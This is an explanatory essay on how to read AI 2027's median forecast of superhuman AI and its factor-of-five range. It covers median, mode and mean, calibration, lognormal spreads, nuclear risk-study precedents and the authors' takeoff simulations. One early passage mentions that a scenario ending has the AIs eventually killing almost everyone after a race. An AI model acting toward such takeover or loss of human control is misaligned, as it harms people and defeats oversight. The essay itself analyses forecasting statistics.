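# How to read a median forecast of superhuman AI that comes with a plausible range

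## The AI 2027 sentence and the terms needed to read it

Forecasts of superhuman AI often consist of a central guess and a range around it. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) of how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. At the end of the 2026 chapters, they explain in a note why their uncertainty grows from that point. Over the course of 2027, AI systems in the scenario go from doing most of a research engineer's job at the leading AI company to outperforming every human at every task. They call this roughly their median guess, meaning that they thought a slower course and a faster one about equally likely, and add that "we think it's plausible that this happens up to ~5x slower or faster." On the plainest reading, a change that takes a year in the scenario could take from about ten weeks to five years.

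The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published the scenario on 3 April 2025 as its first major release. According to the project's *About Us* page, four people wrote the content. Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and written a forecast in 2021 of AI up to 2026. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean specialised in chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it more readable.

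The story is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research while a Chinese rival steals one of its models. It has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps its AIs under control. The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

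The stated goal of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, whereas the team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), offers a recommendation. But a prediction in story form has to include many details that its writers think are individually unlikely, as Lifland told Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. The team tried to get the large matters right, such as the overall timeline, and filled in the rest. Lifland also said that making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a great deal of rewriting, so the team changed little as its numerical forecasts developed. The word "roughly" before "median guess" therefore matters, because the story may not match the team's median forecasts exactly.

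### Why the forecast loosens after 2026

AI 2027 calls its forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, partly because 2026 was nearer and partly because the method changes. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. In the story's 2027, AI systems do enough of the research to speed up those trends, and the size of the speedup is a guess.

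They express the guess as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and about 50 by September. (Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in their reckoning, and computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up progress as a whole about fivefold.)

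Each better system shortens the wait for the next one, so errors accumulate. If the true multiplier in March 2027 were half of what AI 2027 assumed, the next system would arrive later, its help with research would start later, and every subsequent step would be delayed too. If the multiplier were higher than assumed, every later step would come sooner. Diminishing returns could also slow progress, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and Lifland told Filan that the team was very unsure how this would balance against the speedup from better systems. A wide range was natural because in April 2025 nobody had a record of research running at ten times its usual speed from which to extrapolate.

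### A duration, not a date

The factor of five applies to how long one stretch of progress lasts, not to when it begins. If AI reached the research-engineer level in January 2030 and surpassed all humans by the end of that year, the scenario's dates would be off by three years, but the central guess about duration would be exactly right. If the stretch instead began on schedule in January 2027 and took four years, the duration would be far from the central guess but still within the range.

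The team estimated the two quantities in separate documents. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would first have an AI that could take over its coding. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumed this would happen in March 2027 and estimated only the length of the "takeoff", the usual name for the period from AI that automates coding to AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note they added to the website in November 2025 that the 2027 in the title *AI 2027* was the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

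Start and duration are separate but correlated quantities. In the AXRP interview, Lifland reasons that if AI automates coding soon, getting that far took relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, and the remaining distance probably takes relatively little too. An earlier start therefore points to a faster takeoff, and anyone who learns that the start has slipped by three years has a reason to lengthen their central guess for the duration as well.

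A reader also can't find the median duration by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland's median dates for two later milestones were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Both stages had some chance of taking a very long time, which pushed back the median date for the second milestone.

The start and end points of this period vary slightly between accounts. In the sentence, it starts with AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job, a level that OpenBrain's model has more or less reached in January 2027. The takeoff forecast starts two months later, with full automation of coding. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) likewise describes the scenario's 2027 as running from full coding automation to superintelligence. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, while Alexander's summary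 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has it by early 2028. A difference of a couple of months hardly matters if the process takes five years, but it is most of the total if the process takes ten weeks.

### The milestones

The authors divide the takeoff into milestones. Three of them recur in almost every discussion of the forecast.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario's race ending |
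|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all the cognitive work of AI research, including the choice of experiments | August 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

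Kokotajlo and Lifland use numbers to define the vaguer words. A company with an SC could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. "Much better" in the definition of ASI means that the AI's lead over the best human professional is twice that person's lead over the median professional. They also place a superintelligent AI researcher between SAR and ASI.

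The team's later forecasts use two more terms. An "automated coder" has to meet a somewhat lower bar than an SC. "Top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is the team's working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Median, mode and mean

Take someone whose last nine journeys to work lasted 20, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 80 minutes.

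- The **median** is the middle value, 30 minutes: as many journeys took longer as took less.
- The **mode** is the most common value, 20 minutes.
- The **mean** is the total divided by nine, which comes to 35 minutes. One terrible morning pulled it up.

All three are valid answers to how long the journey takes. They differ because a journey can overrun by an hour but can't take less than zero time. Forecasts about AI tend to be lopsided in the same way. A milestone that might come next year might also take decades, so the most likely year can be well before the median year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the median as the time by which there is a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached, and the modal year as the year in which it is most likely to arrive. A forecaster's median can therefore move later while the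 modal year stays the same.

### Ranges, and how often they hold

A plumber who promises to come between eight and noon, without saying how sure they are, has given a **plausible range**, meaning that arrival within it would be no surprise. A courier firm that says a parcel has a 90% chance of arriving between two and four has given a range with a **stated level** of 90%.

**Coverage** is the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated ranges. If a customer records 100 such delivery windows and 70 parcels arrive within them, the coverage is 70%. **Calibration** is agreement between coverage and the stated confidence level over many forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if the overnight low falls inside her 80% ranges on about 80 nights in 100. The courier is not calibrated, because it promised 90% and achieved 70%. Its windows were too narrow for the level it claimed, which is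 called **overprecision**.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A courier who promises every parcel "between dawn and midnight" will almost never be wrong, but the customer still has to stay home all day. A useful forecaster also needs **sharpness**, which means giving ranges as narrow as the evidence allows.

Kokotajlo and colleagues did not say how likely they thought the outcome was to fall within their factor of five. "Plausible" might mean a range they expected to hold half the time or, as a much stronger claim, 95% of the time. Without a stated probability, neither a takeoff of six years, which is outside the range, nor one of four years, which is inside it, would show whether they were well calibrated.

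The same team was more exact elsewhere about one input to the date forecast, the rate at which AI's "time horizon" grows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI succeeds at half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic put its doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Someone could in principle collect many such ranges and count how many contained the true value.

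Even careful evaluators still often give ranges without a stated confidence level. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Like the sentence in *AI 2027*, this estimate has a central figure and a range that extends by a multiple above and below it, although the multiple here is only about one and a half.

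### Confidence intervals and ranges of belief

The factor of five is not a confidence interval, because it has no stated level, though it is easily mistaken for one. In frequentist statistics, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if applied repeatedly to fresh samples, would produce intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that any one interval is right. A forecaster who gives an 80% range, by contrast, believes there is an 80% chance that the outcome in a single case will fall inside it.

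Forecasters often write "CI" for both. Lifland and Jurkovic label their ranges "80% CI", and most of these express their beliefs, informed by data and simulation. An exception is the "80% CI" for a curve they fit to past scores on a test of AI research skills. It reflects only their uncertainty about the highest achievable score, and they warn that it does not represent their actual state of belief.

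The warning points to a distinction that matters throughout the team's work. A **within-model forecast** is what a quantitative model produces, assuming the model is correct. An **all-things-considered forecast** is what the forecaster believes after allowing for the model's faults and omissions. For example, a satnav's arrival time is a within-model forecast, which a driver who knows that the schools have just let out might adjust to reach an all-things-considered one. In April 2025 Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was later than his models' medians, partly because he gave some weight to the possibility that the models were mistaken or missing factors. The factor of five belongs with the all-things-considered forecasts, since it is introduced with "we think" and tied to no particular model run.

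That leaves three questions about the sentence. What does a forecaster commit to by giving a median and a fivefold range, but no probability for that range? Why do readers and reporters so often keep the median and drop the range? How can anyone check whether a forecaster's ranges are the right width when the event will happen at most once?

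## What a median with a factor-of-five range implies mathematically

Dividing and multiplying *AI 2027*'s median of about twelve months by five gives a range of 2.4 to 60 months. The longest duration is therefore 25 times the shortest. A reader who takes "a factor of five" to mean that the longest is only five times the shortest will imagine a range around twelve months of roughly five months to a little over two years, which is far too narrow.

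Both ends of the range differ from the 12-month median by a factor of five, but the upper end is further away in months. The lower end, 2.4 months, is 9.6 months below the median, and the upper end, 60 months, is 48 months above it. Anyone who saw only the two ends and used their midpoint, about 31 months, as the central estimate would get a figure more than two and a half times the median.

### Why ratios suit durations

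The time a job takes is the amount of work divided by the speed of working. Suppose a forecaster knows that a takeoff would last 12 months at a baseline speed, and thinks the actual speed is equally likely to be five times the baseline or one fifth of it. The takeoff then lasts either 2.4 or 60 months, for an average of 31 months. But the average speed is 2.6 times the baseline, and at that speed the takeoff would last only 4.6 months. The "average" takeoff therefore depends on whether the forecaster averages times or speeds.

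Medians avoid this problem because if the speed is equally likely to fall above or below some value, the duration is equally likely to fall above or below the corresponding duration. Ranges expressed as ratios also convert directly, since a factor of five in speed is a factor of five in time.

Plus-or-minus ranges work badly for quantities that can't be negative. Twelve months plus or minus 48 would start at minus 36 months. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, collected many examples of this mistake from scientific journals. One paper gave the insulin concentration in rats' blood as 296 plus or minus 172 picomoles per litre. If those figures described a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, 4% of the rats would have a negative insulin concentration.

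Limpert and Stahel recommend a "times-divide" range instead. For the rats, they calculate a centre of 256 and a factor of 1.71. Dividing and multiplying the centre by 1.71 gives a range that should contain about two thirds of the rats. Doing this twice gives a range of 87 to 753, which should contain about 95% of them. The AI 2027 range has the same form, with a centre of twelve months and a factor of five.

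The standard curve for such quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Limpert, Stahel and Abbt explain in *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (2001) that many independent influences produce a normal distribution if their effects add and a lognormal one if their effects multiply. For example, if a bacterial culture typically reaches a million cells, one more round of division makes two million and one fewer leaves half a million.

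Many of the quantities that determine the length of a takeoff also multiply together. Research output depends on how many AI workers a company can run, how fast each one works, how many experiments its computers allow and how much each experiment teaches. Suppose there are five such unknowns, each uncertain by a factor of two. If all five rose and fell together, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If they are independent, their errors will probably partly cancel. Independent uncertainties combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. Five independent unknowns of this size are therefore enough to produce a range like the one in AI 2027.

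The lognormal is still only an approximation. A takeoff consists of successive stages whose durations add up. If one unknown, such as how quickly returns to research diminish, stretches every stage in the same proportion, it multiplies the total by the same factor. But if the stages vary independently, their total is not exactly lognormal. Running experiments and training a model also take some minimum time, whereas a lognormal allows durations arbitrarily close to zero.

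### From a factor of five to a spread

Two numbers define a lognormal distribution. One is the median, here twelve months. The other is σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration, which measures the forecast's spread.

A range of five times each way extends ln 5, or 1.61, on either side of the median on the logarithmic scale (ln is the natural logarithm). In a bell curve, the middle 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre and the middle 90% within 1.64. Calling this number of standard deviations z gives

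σ = ln 5 / z

If the stated level is 90%, for example, σ is 1.61 / 1.64, or 0.98. The other quantities follow from σ:

- mode = 12 × exp(−σ²)
- mean = 12 × exp(σ²/2)
- chance of more than 24 months = 1 − Φ(ln 2 / σ)

Here exp is the inverse of ln, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. The 2 in ln 2 is the ratio of 24 months to the median.

We can't calculate z, and therefore σ, unless the forecast states what probability the range covers. The table shows how much that probability matters. Every row has a median of twelve months and a range of 2.4 to 60 months.

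| Stated level of the range | z | σ | Mode | Mean | Chance of more than 24 months | Chance of more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 2.39 | about a day | 207 months | 39% | 17% |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.26 | 2.5 months | 26 months | 29% | 3% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.98 | 4.6 months | 19 months | 24% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 0.82 | 6.1 months | 17 months | 20% | 0.3% |

From the bottom row to the top, the chance of a takeoff longer than two years roughly doubles, while the chance of one longer than ten years rises more than sixtyfold. The missing level therefore has a moderate effect on probabilities for durations near the median and a very large effect on those for extreme durations. Because the distribution is symmetric in ratios, the chance of a takeoff longer than 24 months equals the chance of one shorter than six months.

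The 50% row is hard to believe. It has a most likely duration of about a day, less time than it takes to train a large model, and a mean of 17 years. Someone who really thought that the range had only an even chance of holding would need a different curve, at least at the short end. The other three rows are all beliefs that a sensible person could hold. (Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast does attach probabilities to durations.)

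### The engineers' error factor

Engineers who assess the risks of spacecraft and power stations have long used ranges like this one, but theirs always cover the same probability. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which Britton, Al Hassan and Ring wrote for aerospace engineers, defines the "error factor" of a lognormal distribution as the 95th percentile divided by the median, which equals the median divided by the 5th percentile. An error factor of five therefore describes a 90% range and corresponds to the third row of the table.

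Limpert and Stahel propose a different convention. Their basic times-divide range holds about two thirds of the values, so "twelve months, times or divided by five" would have a σ of 1.61, a mean of 44 months and a 33% chance of lasting more than two years. A risk engineer and a biologist could each read the AI 2027 range correctly by the standards of their own field and get means of 19 and 44 months, respectively.

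Even a stated confidence level isn't always reliable. Britton and colleagues warn that experts tend to be overconfident. Asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles of an uncertain quantity, they are likely to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. If that happened with a factor of five, the forecaster's 90% range would contain the true value only half the time. The real chance of a takeoff longer than five years would be one in four, not the one in twenty the forecaster had allowed.

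The best-known precedent for an unlabelled factor of five is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, which estimated the risks of accidents at American nuclear power stations. The estimates had to be indirect, because no commercial plant in the country had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. Notes under the main charts in the executive summary give the approximate uncertainty as "factors of 1/5 and 5 on probabilities", but give no confidence level. For the largest recorded natural and man-made disasters, the same notes give unequal factors of 1/20 and 5, meaning that the estimate was more likely to be far too high than far too low.

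Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study for the regulator in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a reactor core melting was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. They blamed scarce data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one step of the calculation to the next. They also complained that the study's executive summary, by far its most widely read part, didn't emphasise the uncertainty enough.

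A report for EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, treated the study's error bars as running from the 5th to the 95th percentile and judged them too small by a factor of 13. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, concluded that the upper factor on the study's probabilities of early deaths from accidents should have been about 20 instead of five, but also that the median probabilities might be 12 times too high. Together, these two corrections lower the top of the range from five times the original median to 20/12, or about 1.7 times, and lower the bottom much further. A forecast can thus have the wrong centre and the wrong width, and correcting the width alone may move one end of the range in the wrong direction.

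### Why the mode, median and mean part

Suppose the range in AI 2027 covers 90% of the probability. By symmetry, the takeoff then has a 45% chance of lasting 2.4 to 12 months and a 45% chance of lasting 12 to 60 months. The first 45% is spread over only 9.6 months, an average of nearly five percentage points per month, while the second is spread over 48 months, an average of less than one point per month. The most likely month therefore comes well before the median, and the formula puts the mode at 4.6 months.

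The mean lies above the twelve-month median. Halving the duration subtracts six months, while doubling it adds twelve. These two changes are equally likely in a lognormal forecast, so the long durations outweigh the short ones in the average and raise the mean to 19 months. As the spread σ grows, the mode falls towards zero and the mean rises without limit, while the median stays at twelve months.

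"Most likely" also depends on how the forecaster divides time. With one-month slots, the most likely slot in this example is the fifth month. With one-year slots, it is the first year, which has a 50% chance. If every slot spans the same ratio, such as 3 to 6 months and 6 to 12 months, the probability is highest around the median. Dates are usually divided into calendar years, but there is no obvious convention for durations, so a median is easier to interpret.

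For some purposes the mean matters most. If the range is read as an 80% interval, an organisation that has to pay $1 million a month to monitor AI companies throughout the takeoff has an even chance of spending less than $12 million, but its expected cost is $26 million. An insurer that charged $12 million to cover the bill would lose money on average.

Confusing the median, mean and mode can therefore change a forecast substantially. Britton and colleagues give the example of a component with an estimated failure rate of 50 per million hours and an error factor of 9. If the 50 is a median, the mean is 122. If it is a mode, the median is 298 and the mean is 727. If it is a mean, the median is 20. They found that engineers typically treat the estimate as a mean, often without a good reason, and they recommend treating it as a median, which doesn't change with the error factor.

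The same exercise on a twelve-month takeoff, with a factor of five at the 90% level, gives the following results.

| What the twelve months stands for | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 12 months | 31 months | 50 months |
| Median | 4.6 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| Mean | 2.9 months | 7.4 months | 12 months |

The twelve months in AI 2027 are roughly a median, so the middle row is the right one for the takeoff.

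### Fatter tails and the chance of "never"

The lognormal is convenient, but other distributions have the same median and the same 90% range. The log-logistic looks similar but has fatter tails, so it gives extreme durations more probability. The log-Cauchy is an extreme case, tightly bunched around the median but with very fat tails. All three curves below have a median of twelve months and a 5% chance of more than 60 months.

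| Curve | Chance of more than 2 years | Chance of more than 5 years | Chance of more than 25 years | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 24% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 19 months |
| Log-logistic | 22% | 5% | 1 in 360 | 21 months |
| Log-Cauchy | 11% | 5% | 1 in 40 | infinite |

It would be almost impossible to distinguish the lognormal and log-logistic curves using a handful of ordinary outcomes, but the log-logistic makes a 25-year takeoff more than five times as likely as the lognormal does. The log-Cauchy makes it 50 times as likely. If the forecast stated the probability that its range covers, readers would know how likely the outcome is to fall outside the range, but not how far outside. Someone who cares about very long takeoffs would need to ask for more percentiles, such as the 99th.

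The mean can be infinite even if every takeoff eventually finishes, because the rare outcomes are so long that they dominate the average despite their low probability. The median and the range are still well defined, which is another reason forecasters often prefer medians for uncertain dates and durations.

A takeoff might also never finish. AI could automate coding and then stall, or governments could stop the research for good. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening, and that the twelve-month median and the 90% range apply only if the takeoff does finish. The chance that the duration falls between 2.4 and 60 months is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The overall median rises to about 14 months, because it is now the time by which about 56% of the takeoffs that finish have done so (0.5 / 0.9). The 10% chance of never finishing also makes the mean infinite again.

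Without that condition, a forecaster who believed in a 10% chance of "never" could not give an ordinary 90% range, because such a range leaves only 5% of the probability above its upper end. If the chance of "never" exceeded 50%, even the median would be "never". The sentence in AI 2027 doesn't specify whether its median covers every possible future or only those in which AI surpasses humans at everything. If the chance of "never" is small, this choice hardly affects the median, but it can determine whether the upper end of the range is a date.

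### Adding a duration to a start date

Many readers care more about when a takeoff ends than how long it lasts. Adding the median duration to the median start date often gives the wrong median end date.

Suppose the takeoff is equally likely to start at the beginning of 2027, 2029 or 2033, and equally likely to last 0.2, 1 or 5 years. The durations are rounded from AI 2027. If start and duration are independent, there are nine equally likely end dates, shown here in decimal years (2027.2 is about ten weeks into 2027).

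| Start | Lasts 0.2 years | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2027.2 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 2029 | 2029.2 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 2033 | 2033.2 | 2034 | 2038 |

The median start is 2029 and the median duration is one year, which add up to 2030, but the median end date is 2032. The nine end dates, in order, are 2027.2, 2028, 2029.2, 2030, 2032, 2033.2, 2034, 2034 and 2038.

The two medians add up to too early a date because both lists are lopsided. A late start or a long duration adds several years, while an early start or a short duration subtracts at most two. A five-year takeoff ends after 2030 even if it starts in 2027, and a takeoff that starts in 2033 ends after 2030 even if it takes ten weeks. If the possible starts were 2027, 2029 and 2031 and the possible durations were zero, one and two years, both lists would be symmetric and the medians would add up to the median end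 date. Means add up even when the lists are lopsided. In the table, the mean start of about 2029.7 plus the mean duration of about 2.1 years gives 2031.7, the mean of the nine end dates.

If start and duration were perfectly correlated, so that an early start always went with a fast takeoff and a late start with a slow one, the only possible end dates would be 2027.2, 2030 and 2038. The median would then be 2030, and each extreme would have a one-in-three chance instead of one in nine. Lifland expects some correlation, which would put a realistic forecast between this case and independence. Treating start and duration as independent would make the median end date too late and the range too narrow.

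The same problem arises in quantitative models of AI progress, which have many uncertain inputs, or parameters, such as how quickly AI's time horizon grows. The AI Futures Project reports two kinds of result from its models. One is the date from a single run with every parameter set to its median. The other is the median date from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with a new random value for each parameter. The project warns that the two dates sometimes differ significantly. The single run is easier to explain, but only the simulation gives the date by which, according to the model, the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving.

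AI 2027 combines a modal start date with a roughly median takeoff duration, so its end date was neither the authors' modal nor their median date for superintelligence. In the table above, a start in 2027 followed by a one-year takeoff ends in 2028, and two of the nine possibilities, or 22%, end that early. The table's numbers are invented, but Alexander describes the real scenario similarly in Astral Codex Ten. He suggests thinking of it as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", that is, faster than about four fifths of the possibilities. A reader can accept one year as the median takeoff duration and still expect the events to happen later than AI 2027 depicts.

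### When the tails matter more than the median

Britton and colleagues give an engineering example that compares two designs. The established design has a mean failure rate of 50 per million hours and an error factor of 3. The alternative has two components, either of which can do the job alone, with estimated failure rates of 150 and 200 and error factors of 6 and 9. A common cause could also disable both components. Which design appears safer depends on whether analysts treat the 150 and 200 as means, medians or modes, because each reading implies a different chance of very high failure rates.

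Something similar can happen with a takeoff forecast. Suppose a government would need four months after AI automates coding to put emergency safeguards in place. It could prepare them in advance for $15 million. If it doesn't, and the takeoff takes less than four months, the damage will be $100 million. If the median forecast is twelve months, the government seems to have plenty of time.

The government minimises its expected costs by preparing in advance if the chance of a takeoff shorter than four months is more than 15%. Four months is a third of the median, so in a lognormal forecast that chance is Φ(−ln 3 / σ).

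| Stated level of the range | Chance of less than 4 months | Expected damage without preparation | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | $32 million | Prepare |
| 80% | 19% | $19 million | Prepare |
| 90% | 13% | $13 million | Wait |
| 95% | 9% | $9 million | Wait |

Every row has the same twelve-month median and the same factor of five, so whether preparation is worthwhile depends entirely on the confidence level, which the forecaster left out. If the damage were $1 billion, though, preparing would be worthwhile at any chance above 1.5%, and the government could act without knowing which row was right.

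## How the sentence compares with the authors' published distributions

Kokotajlo and Lifland published 80% ranges for the length of the takeoff alongside *AI 2027*. We can use these ranges to check the factor of five, which has no stated probability. The two sets of figures are close at the median and the fast end of the range, but very far apart at the slow end.

### How the takeoff forecast works

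The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), far better at AI research than the best humans, comes between SAR and ASI, so there are three gaps. For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI help or more computing power for training. They also estimate how many times faster AI would make research at the start and end of the gap. A simulation draws a human-only time at random, gradually raises the research speed from the starting estimate to the ending one, and records how long the crossing takes.

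| Gap | Human-only time (median and 80% range) | AI speed-up from start to end |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 |

The estimate for the gap from SC to SAR combines three cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They give 25% to a case in which the AI lacks only the right training, which humans could provide in about two years. In the remaining 60%, either the training needs far more computing power or the AI has a deeper limitation, such as needing too much data to learn, and humans would take about five years to reach an SAR.

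They estimate that an SC would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. If the speed-up then climbs smoothly from 5 to 25, four years of human work takes about five months. The simulation's median for this gap is a little shorter, about 0.3 years, because it includes the 15% chance that there is no gap.

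The million years in the bottom row come from diminishing returns. If each discovery makes the next one much harder, human researchers might in practice never get from SIAR to ASI. By the same arithmetic, the AIs would take about two months to do the median of 95 human years of work, and more than a thousand years to do a million. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the model that replaced this one, calls the team's earlier estimate of diminishing returns crude. The team had worked backwards from its guess at the time between SC and SAR, so any error in that guess carried over into the later gaps.

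### Four times faster, sixty times slower

The simulation assumes that SC arrives in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't grow afterwards. On those assumptions, Kokotajlo and Lifland give these dates:

| Milestone | Median and 80% range | Median time after SC | Fast end | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 4 months | no time at all | 12 months, 3 times slower |
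| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 8 months | 2 months, 4 times faster | about 7 years, at least 10 times slower |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 13 months | 3 months, about 4 times faster | over 70 years, more than 60 times slower |

The median of 13 months is close to the twelve in the sentence. Dividing 13 months by five gives 2.6, slightly less than the three months at the bottom of the 80% range. In the simulation, the chance of a takeoff shorter than 2.6 months is therefore a bit under 10%.

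On the slow side, a factor of five would stretch 13 months to 65 and put ASI in August 2032. The simulation gives at least a 10% chance to dates after 2100, and there must be some additional chance of dates between 2032 and 2100. A reader who took five years as roughly the longest takeoff the team considered likely would therefore miss a large part of its published forecast.

The scenario's takeoff is faster than the simulation's median. It takes nine months, from SC in March 2027 to ASI in December. That is close to the sum of the median times for the three gaps, which are roughly four, three and a half, and two months. The simulation's median for the whole takeoff is longer than that sum because any one of the gaps might take years.

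### Can the two be reconciled?

The most promising explanation is the assumption about computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland held training compute constant to isolate the effect of better software. A real company whose software research stalled would probably keep buying chips, which would eventually restart its progress. The AI Futures Project reports that both very fast and very slow takeoffs became less likely when the team let compute grow in its next model. The factor of five applies to a world where compute grows, so its slow side should be shorter than the supplement's.

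It is hard to tell how much shorter. In December 2025, the new model with Lifland's parameters gave a 57% chance that getting from an automated coder to ASI would take more than three years. He lowered this to 40% after allowing for things the model left out, such as AI speeding up chip design and production. The model also has a slower median takeoff, so we can't infer from these figures what the team believed in April. But they show that a slow takeoff can have a substantial chance even when compute is growing.

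The difference in starting points explains very little. The period in the sentence starts two months before SC. Adding two months to every duration gives a median of 15 months and a range from five months to over 70 years. The fast end is then only three times faster than the median, and the slow end is still about 60 times slower.

The difference in end points could matter more. The sentence describes an AI that eclipses all humans at all tasks, which it could do by a small margin, while ASI requires a much larger lead. AI would reach the lower bar sooner, especially if returns to research diminish sharply near the end, but Kokotajlo and Lifland gave no range for when that would happen.

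Perhaps the "plausible" range was meant to cover less than 80% of the probability. A narrower range would bring the slow end in from beyond 2100, but it would also bring the fast end closer to the median. At 60%, for example, the fast end would be less than about four times faster than the median. The simulated distribution is lopsided even in ratios, so no range that leaves out equal probability at each end extends a factor of five on both sides of the median.

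It is also not entirely clear whose median the sentence gives. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he and other members of the team expected automation to progress more slowly than in the scenario. FutureSearch forecasters who contributed to the supplement gave a median of 0.55 years for the gap from SC to SAR, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

The "~5x" was most likely a round figure for the authors' overall judgement, which allowed for growing compute and didn't try to include cases where progress stalls for decades. It is therefore a fair summary of the fast side. The supplement better shows how uncertain they were about the slow side, although its upper limit depends on an assumption that nobody expects to hold.

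### Who expected the superhuman coder when

Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to estimate when the takeoff would start. In their time-horizon model, they began with the length of the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability, about 15 minutes in March 2025, and estimated how long it would take to reach the length required for an SC. Lifland put that requirement at ten years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

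Their benchmarks-and-gaps model first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then added time for obstacles the test leaves out, such as very large codebases and projects without clear feedback. FutureSearch supplied its own numbers for this model. The forecasts in the table assume no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption, except for the bottom row, which adjusts for factors outside the models.

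| Forecast of SC, April 2025 (median and 80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no forecast |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

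Nobody's all-things-considered median was 2027. FutureSearch's was the latest, and *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, by Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, explains why. The largest disagreement was about how long AI would take to handle work that lacks ready-made feedback, such as tests that show whether a program runs correctly. FutureSearch thought this would take 18 months, while the other forecasters thought it would take four or five months. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, producing examples of it or checking an AI's attempts may take about as long. FutureSearch also expected longer delays from large codebases, from the need to make the AI cheap and fast, and from unforeseen problems such as poor communication between AI agents.

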